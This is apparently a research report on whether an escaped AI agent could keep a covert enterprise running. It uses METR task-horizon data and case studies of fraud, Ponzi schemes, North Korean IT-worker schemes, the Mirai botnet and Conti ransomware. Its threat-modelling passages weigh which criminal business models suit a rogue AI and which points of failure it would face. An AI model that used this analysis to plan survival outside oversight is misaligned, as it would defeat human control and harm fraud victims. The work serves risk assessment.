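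A less encouraging possible explanation for an apparently falling hazard is that tasks differ in difficulty, and the agent's successes on longer tasks are mostly on easy ones. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that at 16 hours the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. If the hazard within each task is constant, then at 160 hours it succeeds on 35% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or about 17% overall. That is far above the 0.1% in the table, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works.

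Zhao proves that this kind of mixture can reproduce any METR curve with b no greater than 1, and that even a hazard that rises within each task can produce the same curve. Success rates at different task lengths therefore can't show that agents become more reliable as they go on. Zhao also measured how often repeated runs of the same task agreed, and the results for five leading models in METR's original data suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising hazard once Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, but in the arithmetic experiment they were harder.

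Retrying helps a rogue agent recover from random slips, but if its failures come mostly from tasks it can't do at all, it might gain much more by choosing a different business. An evaluator's average over many tasks would then understate the prospects of an agent that knew which tasks suited it.

Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's horizons describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length, and that allowing for harder tasks of the same length cuts the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten.

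### How much data would settle it

Nobody has the data to choose between these curves at 160 hours. METR's earlier suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and the human times in its newer suite are mostly estimates. Ord's and Hamilton's comparisons used the earlier data, so a prediction for a month-long task extends the curve to more than five times the length of the longest task in that data.

Testing the most pessimistic curve would take fairly few tasks. If the true success rate at 160 hours were 6%, an agent that attempted 50 different month-long tasks would very probably complete at least one, whereas at 0.1% it would probably complete none. Distinguishing 6% from 9% would take about 550 separate tasks by the usual statistical standards. Having one person do each task once, to confirm how long it takes, would require about 88,000 hours, or 44 working years. That is about 35 times the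 total for all the human attempts in METR's original study.

### What recovery from error changes

The figures for 160 hours also assume that the agent gets only one attempt. Suppose instead the work divides into 40 jobs of four hours each. On METR's curve with b = 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of four-hour jobs. If it must get all 40 right the first time, its chance is about one in 7,500. If it can retry each failed job once, its chance rises to 20%, and with two retries per job it rises to 73%.

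These calculations assume that the agent notices each failure, that failures do no lasting damage, and that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The last assumption is doubtful, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at abandoning a failed approach. Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of unsuccessful runs and attributed 12 of 31 by an early GPT-4 model to repeating actions that had already failed, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder.

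A business doesn't need every job to succeed. If an agent with a 16-hour time horizon botches eight of the online shop's 40 four-hour jobs in a month, the shop loses some money and some customers. Its survival depends on how many failures are fatal, for example by emptying the bank account or, in a covert enterprise, attracting the police. If one failure in 100 is fatal, the shop has a hazard of about 8% a month and an even chance of lasting nearly nine months. If one in ten is fatal, it has an even chance of closing within four weeks, even though the agent's time horizon is the same.

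## How long do frauds last, and who does the work?

People who defraud their own employers typically last about a year before anyone catches them, and groups last no longer than people working alone. These findings come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' (ACFE) survey of its members, which it runs every two years. Each examiner described the largest such case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, which covered 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost the victim $104,000.

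### Fraud inside organisations

The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more. But a lone fraudster typically took $4,600 a month, a pair $10,400, and a group of three or more $27,000. At $27,000 a month, even a group of five would have taken more per person than someone working alone.

Seniority affected duration much more. Frauds by ordinary staff lasted a median of eight months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. Duration also varied by type of fraud, with thefts of cash on hand lasting nine months and false financial statements 24. Expense fraud lasted 18 months, even though each claim takes little work, probably because it cost the victim only about $1,900 a month.

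Among the frauds that examiners eventually caught, a two-year-old fraud was roughly as likely to come to light in the next month as a new one. If the monthly chance of detection were constant, a median duration of 12 months would mean that 25% of frauds lasted more than two years and 3% more than five. In ACFE's data, the figures were 22% and 5%. Including the frauds that nobody ever caught would lower the monthly chance of detection.

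Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from the victim's employees. Most perpetrators forged or altered records, but 11% did not try to hide the fraud.

These fraudsters already had a salary, access to the money and the trust of the people around them, all of which a new covert enterprise would lack. Only 10% had worked for the victim for less than a year, so the 12 months usually leaves out the much longer period they spent getting into a position to steal.

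### Ponzi schemes

A Ponzi scheme pays its earlier investors with money from later ones, so it has to keep finding new investors. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) studied 376 schemes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. From the alleged start to the SEC's first court filing, the schemes lasted a median of 3.1 years and a mean of 4.3, and the middle half lasted between 1.8 and 5.0 years. The median scheme took in $14.7 million from 150 investors, and the perpetrator kept about $2.3 million of that money.

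One person ran 57% of the schemes, so a single fraudster can keep a multimillion-dollar scheme going for years. However, 27% of the schemes paid commissions to outside recruiters.

Larger schemes tend to be older, since raising money takes time. In a group of alleged schemes that Mondaq described, those that raised more than $100 million had lasted nine years on average, compared with three years for those that raised $50–100 million. The oldest ran from 1992 to 2008.

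Ponzi schemes seem to become more likely to end in any given year as they age. If that risk were constant, a median lifespan of 3.1 years would mean that a quarter of schemes ended within 1.3 years and a quarter lasted more than 6.2. The actual figures are 1.8 and 5.0 years, both closer to the median. A rising risk is plausible because a scheme owes its investors more each year. The median scheme promised returns of up to 25% a year, a rate at which a balance that nobody withdraws doubles in about three years. However, the SEC may rarely prosecute schemes that collapse while they are small, which would remove many short ones from the data and produce a similar pattern.

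Studies that count online schemes directly find much shorter lives. *Investigating the concentration of High Yield Investment Programs in the United Kingdom* (2022) tracked 450 websites of a type that is usually a Ponzi scheme. It used survival analysis to account for the 49 sites still online at the end, and found a median life of 43 days and a mean of 118. An earlier study had found a median of 28 days. *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (2017) found that Ponzi schemes written as programs on the Ethereum blockchain averaged 104 days from first transaction to last, and that about three-quarters of the public ones were active for no more than a day.

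Of the 450 websites, 9.5% survived a year, but only about 0.3% would have if their risk of failure had been constant, so most failed quickly and a few lasted a long time. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would conclude that such schemes are fairly durable.

Much of the difference between 43 days and 3.1 years must come from what each study could count, but trust probably explains some of it. Deason and colleagues found that schemes lasted longer when the perpetrator had a social tie to the victims, such as a shared religion, or targeted the elderly. Schemes advertised through mass media ended sooner. A newly escaped AI is more like a website that launches with no reputation and sells to strangers than like a fraudster who recruits from a congregation.

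### North Korea's remote IT workers

North Korea trains software developers and sends them abroad, where they take remote jobs under other people's names and pass their earnings to the state. The overwhelming majority of those abroad, 1,000 to 1,500 workers, are in China, according to MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by eleven countries that monitor sanctions on North Korea (the DPRK). 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) reports that each worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month.

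At those rates, the workers in China would bring in between $42 million and $180 million a year. That is well below the $350–800 million that CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat* estimates for 2024. Workers based inside North Korea and a few very high earners may account for some of the gap, but the national totals are clearly rough.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of 14 North Koreans alleges that two linked companies, one in China and one in Russia, had at least 130 IT workers between them and made at least $88 million between April 2017 and March 2023. None of the 14 has stood trial.

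The group had an ordinary corporate hierarchy. One leader set the goals for both companies, and each company had a president. Below them, "delegation leaders" ran daily operations for at least 50 workers in China, and group leaders supervised the workers directly and sometimes did IT work themselves. The leader expected every worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month. Managers counted job interviews, jobs won, revenue, new accounts and outsiders recruited, and held contests with prizes for the top earners. Nearly everything they counted came from a fairly short piece of work.

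If all 130 people worked throughout the six years, they earned about $9,400 each per month and put in roughly 1.5 million hours. No single job came anywhere near that scale. The indictment describes seven in detail:

| Employer | Time in the job | Payments | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit in Indiana | 15 days | $2,730, after a threat to publish its data | No reason given |
| Technology company in California | 18 days | $2,000 | Someone used its laptop from China |
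| Software company in Oregon | 4 months | $59,000 | No reason given |
| Streaming company in Iowa | 6 months | $95,000 | No reason given |
| Recruitment firm in Texas | 11 months | $50,000 | The worker was secretly subcontracting |
| Nonprofit in New York | 30 months | $158,000 | The FBI warned the employer |
| App company in North Carolina | 43 months | $148,000 | Poor work |

Prosecutors chose these examples, so they may not be typical, but they show how the group could outlast any one job. The seven jobs lasted 13.5 months on average. If all the group's jobs lasted that long on average, 130 workers with one job each would have needed to find about ten new jobs a month to replace the ones they lost. Some workers had more than one job, including one who held the New York and Iowa jobs at the same time for six months, under different names.

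A worker could start earning quickly. The one at the North Carolina company got the job the day after applying. The one at the California company took longer. That worker opened a payment account under a stolen name in May 2021, was hired in September and received the first $2,000 at the end of October. Both joined a group that already had managers, accounts and a supply of identities, and neither case shows how long the group took to build those.

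North Korea's support also makes this a weaker example of a self-sustaining enterprise. The group seems to have earned many times what it spent, since its purpose was to send money home. But the state had already paid to train the workers and could send more of them.

### What the workers bought from others

The developers could do the work they were hired for, but they lacked a legal identity, an American address and a way to receive wages, so they paid other people to provide all three.

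One American stood in for the workers at interviews. According to the indictment, this person initially charged at least $100 per interview and received at least $69,900 in about three and a half years. For the Oregon job, the agreed fee was about $1,000 a week, which would have come to roughly $18,000 over the four months, or 30% of what the company paid.

A Ukrainian broker who supplied identities managed as many as 871 of them and helped run at least three "laptop farms", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Laptop farms are homes where a paid helper keeps the computers that employers send to their supposed staff. The broker also gave his clients a way to receive their pay without opening an American bank account in person. Workers could therefore rent most of what the scheme needed without organising any of it themselves.

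Another network had an American manager. From about 2021 to October 2024, it placed workers at more than 100 US companies and earned over $5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The manager supervised at least five helpers, who kept hundreds of computers in their homes. Shell companies with no staff received millions of dollars in wages and sent much of the money overseas. The manager and five of the helpers together earned nearly $700,000, about 14% of the network's revenue.

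Some helpers earned much less. One host in Nashville received $15,100 for a little over a year's work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Fortune (2025) reported that another charged the North Koreans $176,850.

### Where the scheme fails

Prosecutors have mostly reached the people who supplied identities, addresses and accounts. The network with the American manager lost its helpers after searches at eight locations in October 2024. In April 2026, the court sentenced the manager to nine years in prison and one of the hosts to nearly eight, but eight other defendants were still at large. American authorities seized the broker's website in May 2024, and Polish police arrested him.

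The U.S. Department of Justice announced the Nashville host's sentence along with one other in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. These were the seventh and eighth sentences given to American laptop hosts in five months.

Individual jobs failed for a wider range of reasons. Of the four in the table with a known cause, two ended because the worker's location or identity was discovered. The other two ended because of the work itself, one through subcontracting and one through poor performance. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the workers' competence also limited how long a job lasted.

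None of this has ended the wider scheme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* lists seizures totalling about $2.3 million from the group of 130, less than 3% of the group's alleged takings. The FBI said it had disrupted the group but called it "just the tip of the iceberg". When the organisation loses a helper, it also loses every job that depends on that person's address or accounts, and it has to find a replacement.

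It is less clear how hard the helpers are to replace. MSMT found that the North Koreans had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from IT work or cryptocurrency thefts, and that they relied heavily on helpers in China. 38 North objects that the report lists many separate transactions without showing how they connect, which makes it hard to tell which intermediaries the scheme could easily do without. If a few intermediaries handle most of the money, the scheme is more fragile than the number of people involved would suggest.

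An AI agent might do the developers' work for much less money, but it would still need to pay people like these unless it could pass identity checks by itself. Dealing with them involves many small tasks, and each new helper might get caught or talk to the police.

### Repeated cycles and single stories

In the North Korean scheme, a worker gets a job, collects wages until the employer ends the job, and starts again somewhere else under another name. The new employer knows nothing about the previous employer, so a mistake in one job need not affect the next.

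Business-email fraud works in a similar way. A ring poses as a supplier or an executive, persuades a company to pay money into the wrong account, moves the money on and picks another company. Scam compounds do the same on a much larger scale. These are guarded sites where large numbers of people run online scams, often under duress. A romance or investment scam can take months per victim, but most of that time is spent on short messages, and a colleague with a record of the conversation can take over. The work can also be divided among different people, who find the victims, talk to them and move the money.

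Frauds of this type look like a long series of short tasks. When a method stops working, the operators can drop it and lose only their current victims.

In a Ponzi scheme, each statement to an investor must agree with the last one, and the total that investors believe they own keeps growing. The schemer can't leave a mistake behind, because the same people will still be asking for their money next year. Running a Ponzi scheme looks much more like METR's debugging example.

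Even when only the founder knows how a fraud operates, other people can do part of the work. WinCapita, an online Ponzi scheme with a shell company in Panama, admitted new investors only by invitation from a sponsor, so its members did the recruiting. *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme* (Advisor Perspectives, 2016) reports that only the founder knew how the scheme operated. It is hard to tell whether founders keep this knowledge to themselves because the story is too complicated to share or because anyone who learns it could go to the police.

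Single-story frauds are also exposed to inspection at predictable times. *Information Production and the Duration of Accounting Fraud* (Black, Nilsson and colleagues, 2015) examined false accounts at companies the SEC had taken action against, and found that detection was significantly more likely in the quarter after a company issued audited financial statements. Forged audits seem to have the opposite effect. Regulators were about 40% less likely to detect Ponzi schemes that used them, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* on *The role of accounting in Ponzi schemes* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2021). A fraudster who can produce convincing paperwork therefore has a better chance of keeping the story going, and language models are good at writing documents.

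A fraud with a consistent story can still collapse when the money runs out. Investors had put more than $8 billion into Bernard Madoff's firm, the best-known Ponzi scheme. ACFE's *Ponzi Schemes* recounts how the fraud examiner Harry Markopolos sent the SEC evidence against Madoff in May 2000 and again in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008. The scheme survived these warnings but ended in late 2008, when the stock market fell, investors asked for their money back and Madoff couldn't pay them. Other schemes collapsed the same way, and the SEC's Ponzi cases peaked at 20 in the last quarter of 2009.

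## How much work does a botnet or ransomware group take?

Botnets and ransomware groups are a closer comparison for an AI agent than frauds are, because they depend much more on software, while frauds depend mainly on deceiving people. The first botnet, or network of hijacked computers, appeared in 2001 and sent spam, according to Computerworld. Operators also use botnets for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or server with so much traffic that it stops working, and many rent out their networks.

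Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the group behind it demands money for the key. In large groups, a core team usually develops the software and runs the payment system, while outsiders called affiliates attack the victims and keep part of each ransom.

### Mirai: three people and one summer

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, all aged about 20, built Mirai, a botnet of security cameras, video recorders and home routers, in the summer and autumn of 2016. They pleaded guilty the following year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*.

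Mirai's creators went from writing the control software to hijacking devices in only about a month. Jha and the others wrote the software in about July 2016, according to the plea agreement quoted in eWeek's *Mirai IoT Botnet Creators Plead Guilty for Roles in Cyber-Attacks*, and the botnet began to spread on 1 August. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* reconstructed its growth by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for traffic from infected devices searching for others to infect. Mirai had 834 devices within a minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. In September it fluctuated between 200,000 and 300,000 devices.

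The three divided the programming. CyberTalk (2017) reported that White wrote the part that searched for devices and Jha worked with others on the part that directed them. Norman helped find new weaknesses in devices. They kept changing the program after launch. Antonakakis and colleagues found 24 different builds dating from 7 August to 30 September, although some may have been the same version adapted to different devices.

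If all three men worked full-time from the start of July to the end of September, they put in about 1,500 hours between them. The true figure may well be lower, since Jha was a university student. The longest indivisible task in the record is writing the control software, which would have taken about 170 hours if Jha did all of it himself in July and worked on nothing else that month.

These figures leave out a considerable head start. The security journalist Brian Krebs (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017) described Mirai as the latest in a family of botnets that had been in development and fairly wide use for nearly three years. Jha had been attacking the network of his university, Rutgers, since November 2014, and he and White had founded a company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks. Someone without the earlier code or the experience would have needed longer, though perhaps not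 much longer, because Mirai relied on what Antonakakis and colleagues call "novice malicious techniques".

### What Mirai earned and how it ended

Mirai's operators were trying to make money within a month of launch. In August 2016 Jha contacted an American company that the botnet was attacking and demanded payment to stop. The three also rented parts of the botnet to other criminals. One customer paid for the September attack that knocked Krebs's site offline for nearly four days, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018).

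The best income figure comes from a later venture. Between December 2016 and February 2017, Jha and Norman hijacked more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, and used them for click fraud, which makes advertisers pay for visits that no real person made. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that Jha and his partners admitted receiving about 200 bitcoin, worth over $180,000 at the end of January 2017. Norman's share was about $27,000.

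The $180,000 from click fraud works out to about $60,000 a month over three months, more than twice the typical takings of the larger groups in ACFE's survey. This excludes whatever the men earned from rentals and extortion. Their costs were probably small, since Jha ran Mirai's control system on his own computer at home. By the earlier definition of earning, they seem to have covered their costs almost from the start.

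They were much worse at surviving. The FBI questioned White and Jha soon after Mirai appeared. On 30 September, two months after launch, Jha posted its source code online so that he could plausibly deny being the author if investigators found it on his computer. All three avoided prison because they helped the FBI extensively with other cases. In September 2018 a court sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service. The three together may have spent fewer than 2,500 hours on the original botnet.

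Mirai kept spreading after its creators were no longer involved. Within days, other people were running their own versions, and the total number of infected devices peaked at 600,000 in late November. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests many separate operators. These operators competed for the same devices and sometimes attacked each other. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers.

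By late February 2017, the number of infected devices had dropped to about 100,000, apparently because some internet providers had acted. One Colombian provider's count fell from about 39,000 to about 600. Restarting a device also removed Mirai, so the botnet had to keep infecting devices to stay the same size, as in Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence.

An AI model couldn't copy itself onto security cameras the way Mirai did, because they have nowhere near enough computing power to run it. It could still rent out a botnet, as Mirai's creators did, but it would need more powerful machines to run on.

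### Maintenance and customer support

Building Mirai was mostly programming, but *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, reports that running a service for paying customers involves much more routine work. The researchers did eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. They also searched an archive of more than 70 million posts, dating back to 2002, from 25 forums and chat channels used by cybercriminals. When they asked people how they spent their time, most described tedious maintenance.

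Booters are the first of the three case studies. A booter needs a website, a way to take payments, and servers, and the largest services have dozens of servers. Someone has to rent the servers, set them up, and move everything when a hosting company closes the account. Someone also has to help customers whose payments fail or who don't understand the service. Customers leave quickly when a booter stops working. One provider apologised for a week of failures and asked customers to wait 24 to 48 hours for new servers.

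The study also covers Zeus, a program for stealing bank details that appeared in 2007 and originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy. After someone leaked its source code, nobody needed to buy it. Sellers instead began charging a monthly fee to set up and maintain the program for customers who lacked the skill.

The forums where criminals trade also depend on moderators, who read and approve posts, deal with complaints, and ban spammers and troublemakers. Many moderators are unpaid or earn small sums, often about $20 a month. Forums without moderators fill up with spam or collapse over disputes.

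Collier and colleagues didn't time this work, but the jobs they describe seem to take minutes or hours each, or a day or two at most, and to recur for as long as the service lasts. One booter provider complained of having to repeat the same chore every four hours, or about 180 times a month. The work also seems to require little context. Many administrators relied on rules of thumb picked up from others, often without knowing why the rules worked.

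Even so, services often depend on particular people. Few people are both able and willing to manage the servers, and a booter can quickly lose its reputation and customers when its server manager leaves. Many booters also resell capacity from larger ones (one provider got 70% of its capacity from other sites), so a resignation at one service can disrupt several.

People leave mainly because they are bored. A former provider described losing all motivation after almost a year. A member of one chat channel wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it." Collier and colleagues suggest that the police could exploit this. Even if a site reappears elsewhere, each takedown gives the administrators more dull work, and some of them will give up.

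The interviews are a small sample. The researchers recruited people through booters' websites and chat channels, so they reached a fairly open and unsophisticated part of the business. They also chose to study the work that supports cybercrime, which tells us little about how long it took to write the Zeus malware. Many of these groups hadn't automated their chores because they didn't know how, so the hours they spent partly reflect their lack of skill.

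### From Dyre to Conti

Some groups have lasted much longer than Mirai's creators did, usually under several names. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) describes one that goes back at least to Dyre, a malicious program whose operation was taken down in 2015. The remaining members moved to a new program, Trickbot, which later gave the Ryuk ransomware access to victims' computers. Ryuk scaled down in March 2020, around the time that Conti, another ransomware operation that used Trickbot, emerged.

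People and money moved from one group name to the next. A Trickbot developer known as "max" had worked with many of the people behind Dyre. About 18% of Trickbot's aliases, including "max", appear in Conti's internal chats. The overlap in people may be larger, since some could have changed aliases. Bitcoin addresses that had belonged to Ryuk also sent money to addresses in Conti's chats. Gray and colleagues conclude that the change from Trickbot to Conti was probably a rebranding rather than a reorganisation.

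The chats end in February 2022, so the operation continued for at least six years after the Dyre takedown and survived several more setbacks. Gaps in the chats coincide with periods when police disrupted the group. In May 2021, after a ransomware attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, three large criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware. The former leader of another ransomware group opened a new forum for these advertisements the same month. After a security firm published details of Conti's servers that November, someone using Conti's name was soon recruiting in public and dismissing the damage as minor.

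A political dispute did Conti the most damage. On 27 February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher began publishing the group's chats and other internal files. In May the United States offered up to $10 million for information about its members, and in February 2023 the American and British governments sanctioned seven people by name.

### Conti's workforce

The leak shows how a large ransomware group divided its work. Gray and colleagues read 168,624 messages from Conti's main chat server, about 275 a day, sent between June 2020 and February 2022 under 463 aliases. They worked out people's roles from the conversations, concentrating on the 50 most connected aliases.

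In one message, a manager known as "mango" gave the group's leader a list of teams and their monthly salary budgets:

| Team | People | Monthly salaries | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering (working out how software operates) | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Open-source intelligence (gathering public information) | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
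| New team, with one person yet to start | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

If these 81 people worked ordinary full-time hours, they put in about 13,500 hours a month. If their number stayed the same over the 20 months of the chats, they would have worked 270,000 hours, or 180 times the estimate for Mirai. The list covers only the staff under mango. Other people broke into victims' networks or negotiated ransoms, and the affiliates did much of that work on commission.

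Conti's recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites for programmers, testers, designers and system administrators. Some hires didn't know what the business was. When they asked what the company was called and why they had to take their pay in cryptocurrency, managers gave them vague or false answers. This is good evidence that the work divided easily, because managers must have been able to split it into tasks that made sense to people with little context. One manager sent programmers bulk messages telling them to carry on with a shared list of bugs.

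The most connected people in the chats were managers, who assigned work, paid salaries and approved expenses. Like Collier and colleagues, Gray and colleagues found that the business centred on the mundane work of keeping infrastructure running. The managers held the context of the whole operation. Their job was continuous but consisted of many short messages, so it is hard to say whether it counts as one long task or thousands of small ones.

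Long technical tasks could be missing from the chats, because a programmer who spent six weeks alone on difficult software might appear in only a few messages. Conti also inherited people and tools from Trickbot and Ryuk, so the hardest programming may have happened before the chats began. Gray and colleagues don't state how long any single job took. The record suggests that most of Conti's labour was divisible, but it can't rule out an indivisible task of several weeks.

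### What Conti earned and spent

Gray and colleagues traced $104.4 million of income and $31.2 million of expenses, including $21.9 million in salaries. They found the expenses through the chats, where staff posted Bitcoin addresses when asking for their pay or for reimbursement. The researchers read the ten messages before and after each address to decide what it was for, then looked up the payments, which are public, and converted them to dollars at the price on the day of payment.

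The income figure relied much more on inference. Victims normally paid through a separate system, so the chats contained only five ransom addresses, which accounted for $3.4 million. A public database of ransom payments added $17.1 million. To find the rest, Gray and colleagues looked for payments that resembled known ransoms. The money had to come almost entirely from the sources victims tended to use, then immediately be split in two by a round percentage, with one part for the core team and the other for the affiliate. Some of it also had to end up at an address in the chats. These payments came to $83.9 million, 80% of the total.

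The method probably misses many ransom payments, because only 17 of the 32 confirmed Conti payments had split this way. It may also have picked up some payments that weren't ransoms. Nearly 70% of the traced money came from a group of Bitcoin addresses whose owner the researchers couldn't identify. They thought their total was probably incomplete, since the analysis company Chainalysis had estimated that Conti took in $180 million in 2021 alone.

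Conti's own traced income was $77.9 million. The $104.4 million total, which is more than three times what Conti spent, also includes $26.5 million that the researchers attributed to Ryuk because the payments dated from before March 2020. The $77.9 million includes the affiliates' share, which was usually most of the ransom. Where payments were split, the core team kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%.

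With a 20% share, the core team would have received about $15.6 million of the $77.9 million, enough to cover half of its expenses. To break even, it would have had to keep 40% on average, the top of the observed range. On Chainalysis's estimate, though, a 20% share would have been $36 million in 2021, enough to cover all the traced expenses for 20 months.

The expense figure may also be too high. It includes $21.9 million labelled as salaries, but paying all 463 aliases the average salary in mango's budget for all 20 months would have cost only $16.7 million, and some of those aliases probably belonged to affiliates. Managers' takings could explain part of the difference, since one manager received about $1.2 million. Conti very probably supported itself, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest.

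### How long ransomware groups last

New ransomware groups have recently been disappearing faster. *Threat Actors Surge* (2026), a report by the security company Black Kite, compares groups that first appeared between April and September 2025 with those from the same months of 2024. The median lifespan fell from 12.8 months to 4.9 months. If each group's chance of disappearing were the same every month, that monthly chance would have risen from about 5% to about 13%, and the chance of lasting a year would have fallen from 52% to 18%.

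Black Kite observed both sets of groups for the same length of time, which makes the comparison fair but limits the lifespans it could record. If observation of the newer groups ended in June 2026, the latest month in its data, the longest lifespan it could record for each group was between 9 and 15 months. The 2024 groups' median of 12.8 months is close to that limit, so many of them were probably still active when observation ended, and lifespans may have fallen by more than the recorded difference.

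IBM had earlier estimated that groups lasted an average of 17 months before shutting down or changing their names. A few long-lived groups can raise that mean. If a group's chance of shutting down or changing its name stays constant over time, a mean of 17 months corresponds to a median of about 12, close to Black Kite's figure for 2024. Both companies sell security services and have an interest in describing the threat as fast-changing. Such data also omit groups that fail before they name a victim.

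The shorter lifespans coincided with a rise in the number of groups. Black Kite counted 61 active groups in 2023 and 146 in June 2026, with 61 new ones in the year to March 2026. The five largest groups accounted for 43.6% of all victims that year. Ransomware groups seem to have become easier to start but harder to sustain.

Even a large ransomware group can disappear. RansomHub was the most active group in one Black Kite report, with 736 victims, but it disappeared in May 2025 and had none in the next report. Black Kite notes that the affiliates, and what they know about victims, don't necessarily disappear when the group's name does. Other groups grew as RansomHub declined, but Black Kite found no direct evidence that any one of them had replaced it.

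These lifespans therefore measure how long each name was used. The Conti name was about two years old when the group's chats leaked, but some of its members had worked together since at least 2015. Mirai's software outlasted its team, and strangers were still using versions of it in late 2017, more than a year after its creators had given it up. A group that changes its name loses some of its reputation with affiliates and customers, but it can keep its staff, software and money.

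A rogue AI would be both the worker and the software, and losing its name would matter only to the extent that it depended on its reputation. The relevant risk is losing every copy, or every source of income, at once. Black Kite's figures probably overstate that risk, because they count a group that restarts under a new name as one group ending and another starting.

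## How long does a start-up take to pay its own way?

Lawful start-ups, like frauds and botnets, must find an income before their money runs out, though they don't need to hide. They are also far better documented, because researchers can interview lawful founders before anyone knows whether the business will work, while most of what they know about criminal groups comes from those that police caught or insiders exposed. About one founder in three makes a profit within six years, and those who do typically take about two years from their first step in starting the business.

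### Following founders from the first step

The Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics (PSED) recruited Americans while they were still setting up their businesses, so it includes people who gave up before registering a company, whom most business statistics miss. A survey firm phoned a representative sample of households to find adults who considered themselves to be starting a firm, had worked on it in the past 12 months, expected to own at least part of it, and did not yet have it operating as a business (Curtin and Reynolds 2021, *Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics, PSED I, II Harmonized Transitions Outcomes Data*). The first round, in 1998–2000, found 830 founders. The second, in 2005–06, screened 31,845 people to find 1,214. Interviewers then called the founders back roughly once a year, for about four years in the first round and up to six in the second.

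*Does start-up financing influence start-up speed?*, by Hechavarría, Matthews and Reynolds, analysed the 1,409 start-ups with complete timelines. It counted a start-up as a new firm once it had positive monthly cash flow in three of the past 12 months (in the first round) or six (in the second). By the end of the interviews, 402 start-ups (29%) had become new firms, founders had abandoned 547 (39%), and founders were still working on the other 460 (33%).

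The median time from the first step was 24 months for start-ups that became new firms and 29 months for those that founders abandoned. The mean time to either outcome was 46 months because a few founders took extremely long, including one who took nearly 49 years.

These times probably overstate how long a typical start-up takes. Founders had been working on their businesses for 22 months on average before the first interview, so PSED was less likely to include those who succeeded or gave up quickly.

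The one-in-three figure comes from *Start-up Actions and Outcomes* (Reynolds, 2016), which combined data on 2,500 start-ups from the United States, Australia, China and Sweden. The share was lowest in the United States. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of the American data, in which 80% of the time and money went into start-ups that were not profitable a year after they began. The two years a successful founder spends therefore leave out most of the effort that founders collectively put in for each success.

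The number of hours is less certain. In the first round, the average founder had already put in more than six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, and was still setting up. Hechavarría and colleagues give a mean of 9,853 hours per team. They describe it as a monthly figure, but an average team of 1.7 people could not work that many hours in a month, so it is presumably a total. Outliers may inflate it, as they did the mean for funding, which fell from $310,039 to $31,888 when the researchers left out the most extreme values. A typical start-up probably takes between 1,000 and several thousand hours of work to reach a profit.

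### Four milestones

How long a start-up takes to pay its own way depends heavily on what an evaluator counts as doing so. *New Firm Gestation* (Miller and Reynolds, 1992) raised a similar problem about a firm's date of birth, which could be the date of the founder's personal commitment, first hire, first financing or first sale. For a self-sustaining enterprise, the useful milestones are making a first sale, covering running costs, covering the founder's living costs, and growing from earnings.

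Suppose one person sells a software tool for $20 a month and gains ten customers every month. Servers and other services cost $200 a month, and the founder needs $3,000 a month to live on. Later the founder wants to pay a second person the same amount.

| Milestone | Monthly revenue needed | Customers | Month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | $20 | 1 | 1 |
| Running costs | $200 | 10 | 1 |
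| Founder's living costs as well | $3,200 | 160 | 16 |
| A second person's pay as well | $6,200 | 310 | 31 |

The business takes between a few days and two and a half years to cover its own costs, even though the founder does the same work throughout.

Real first sales can also come quickly. Of the start-ups that used Atlas, Stripe's online service for setting up companies, 20% charged a customer within 30 days of incorporation in 2025, compared with 8% in 2020. Stripe's chief executive, Collison (2025), put the number of Atlas start-ups at more than 23,000 so far that year in *Atlas Year*.

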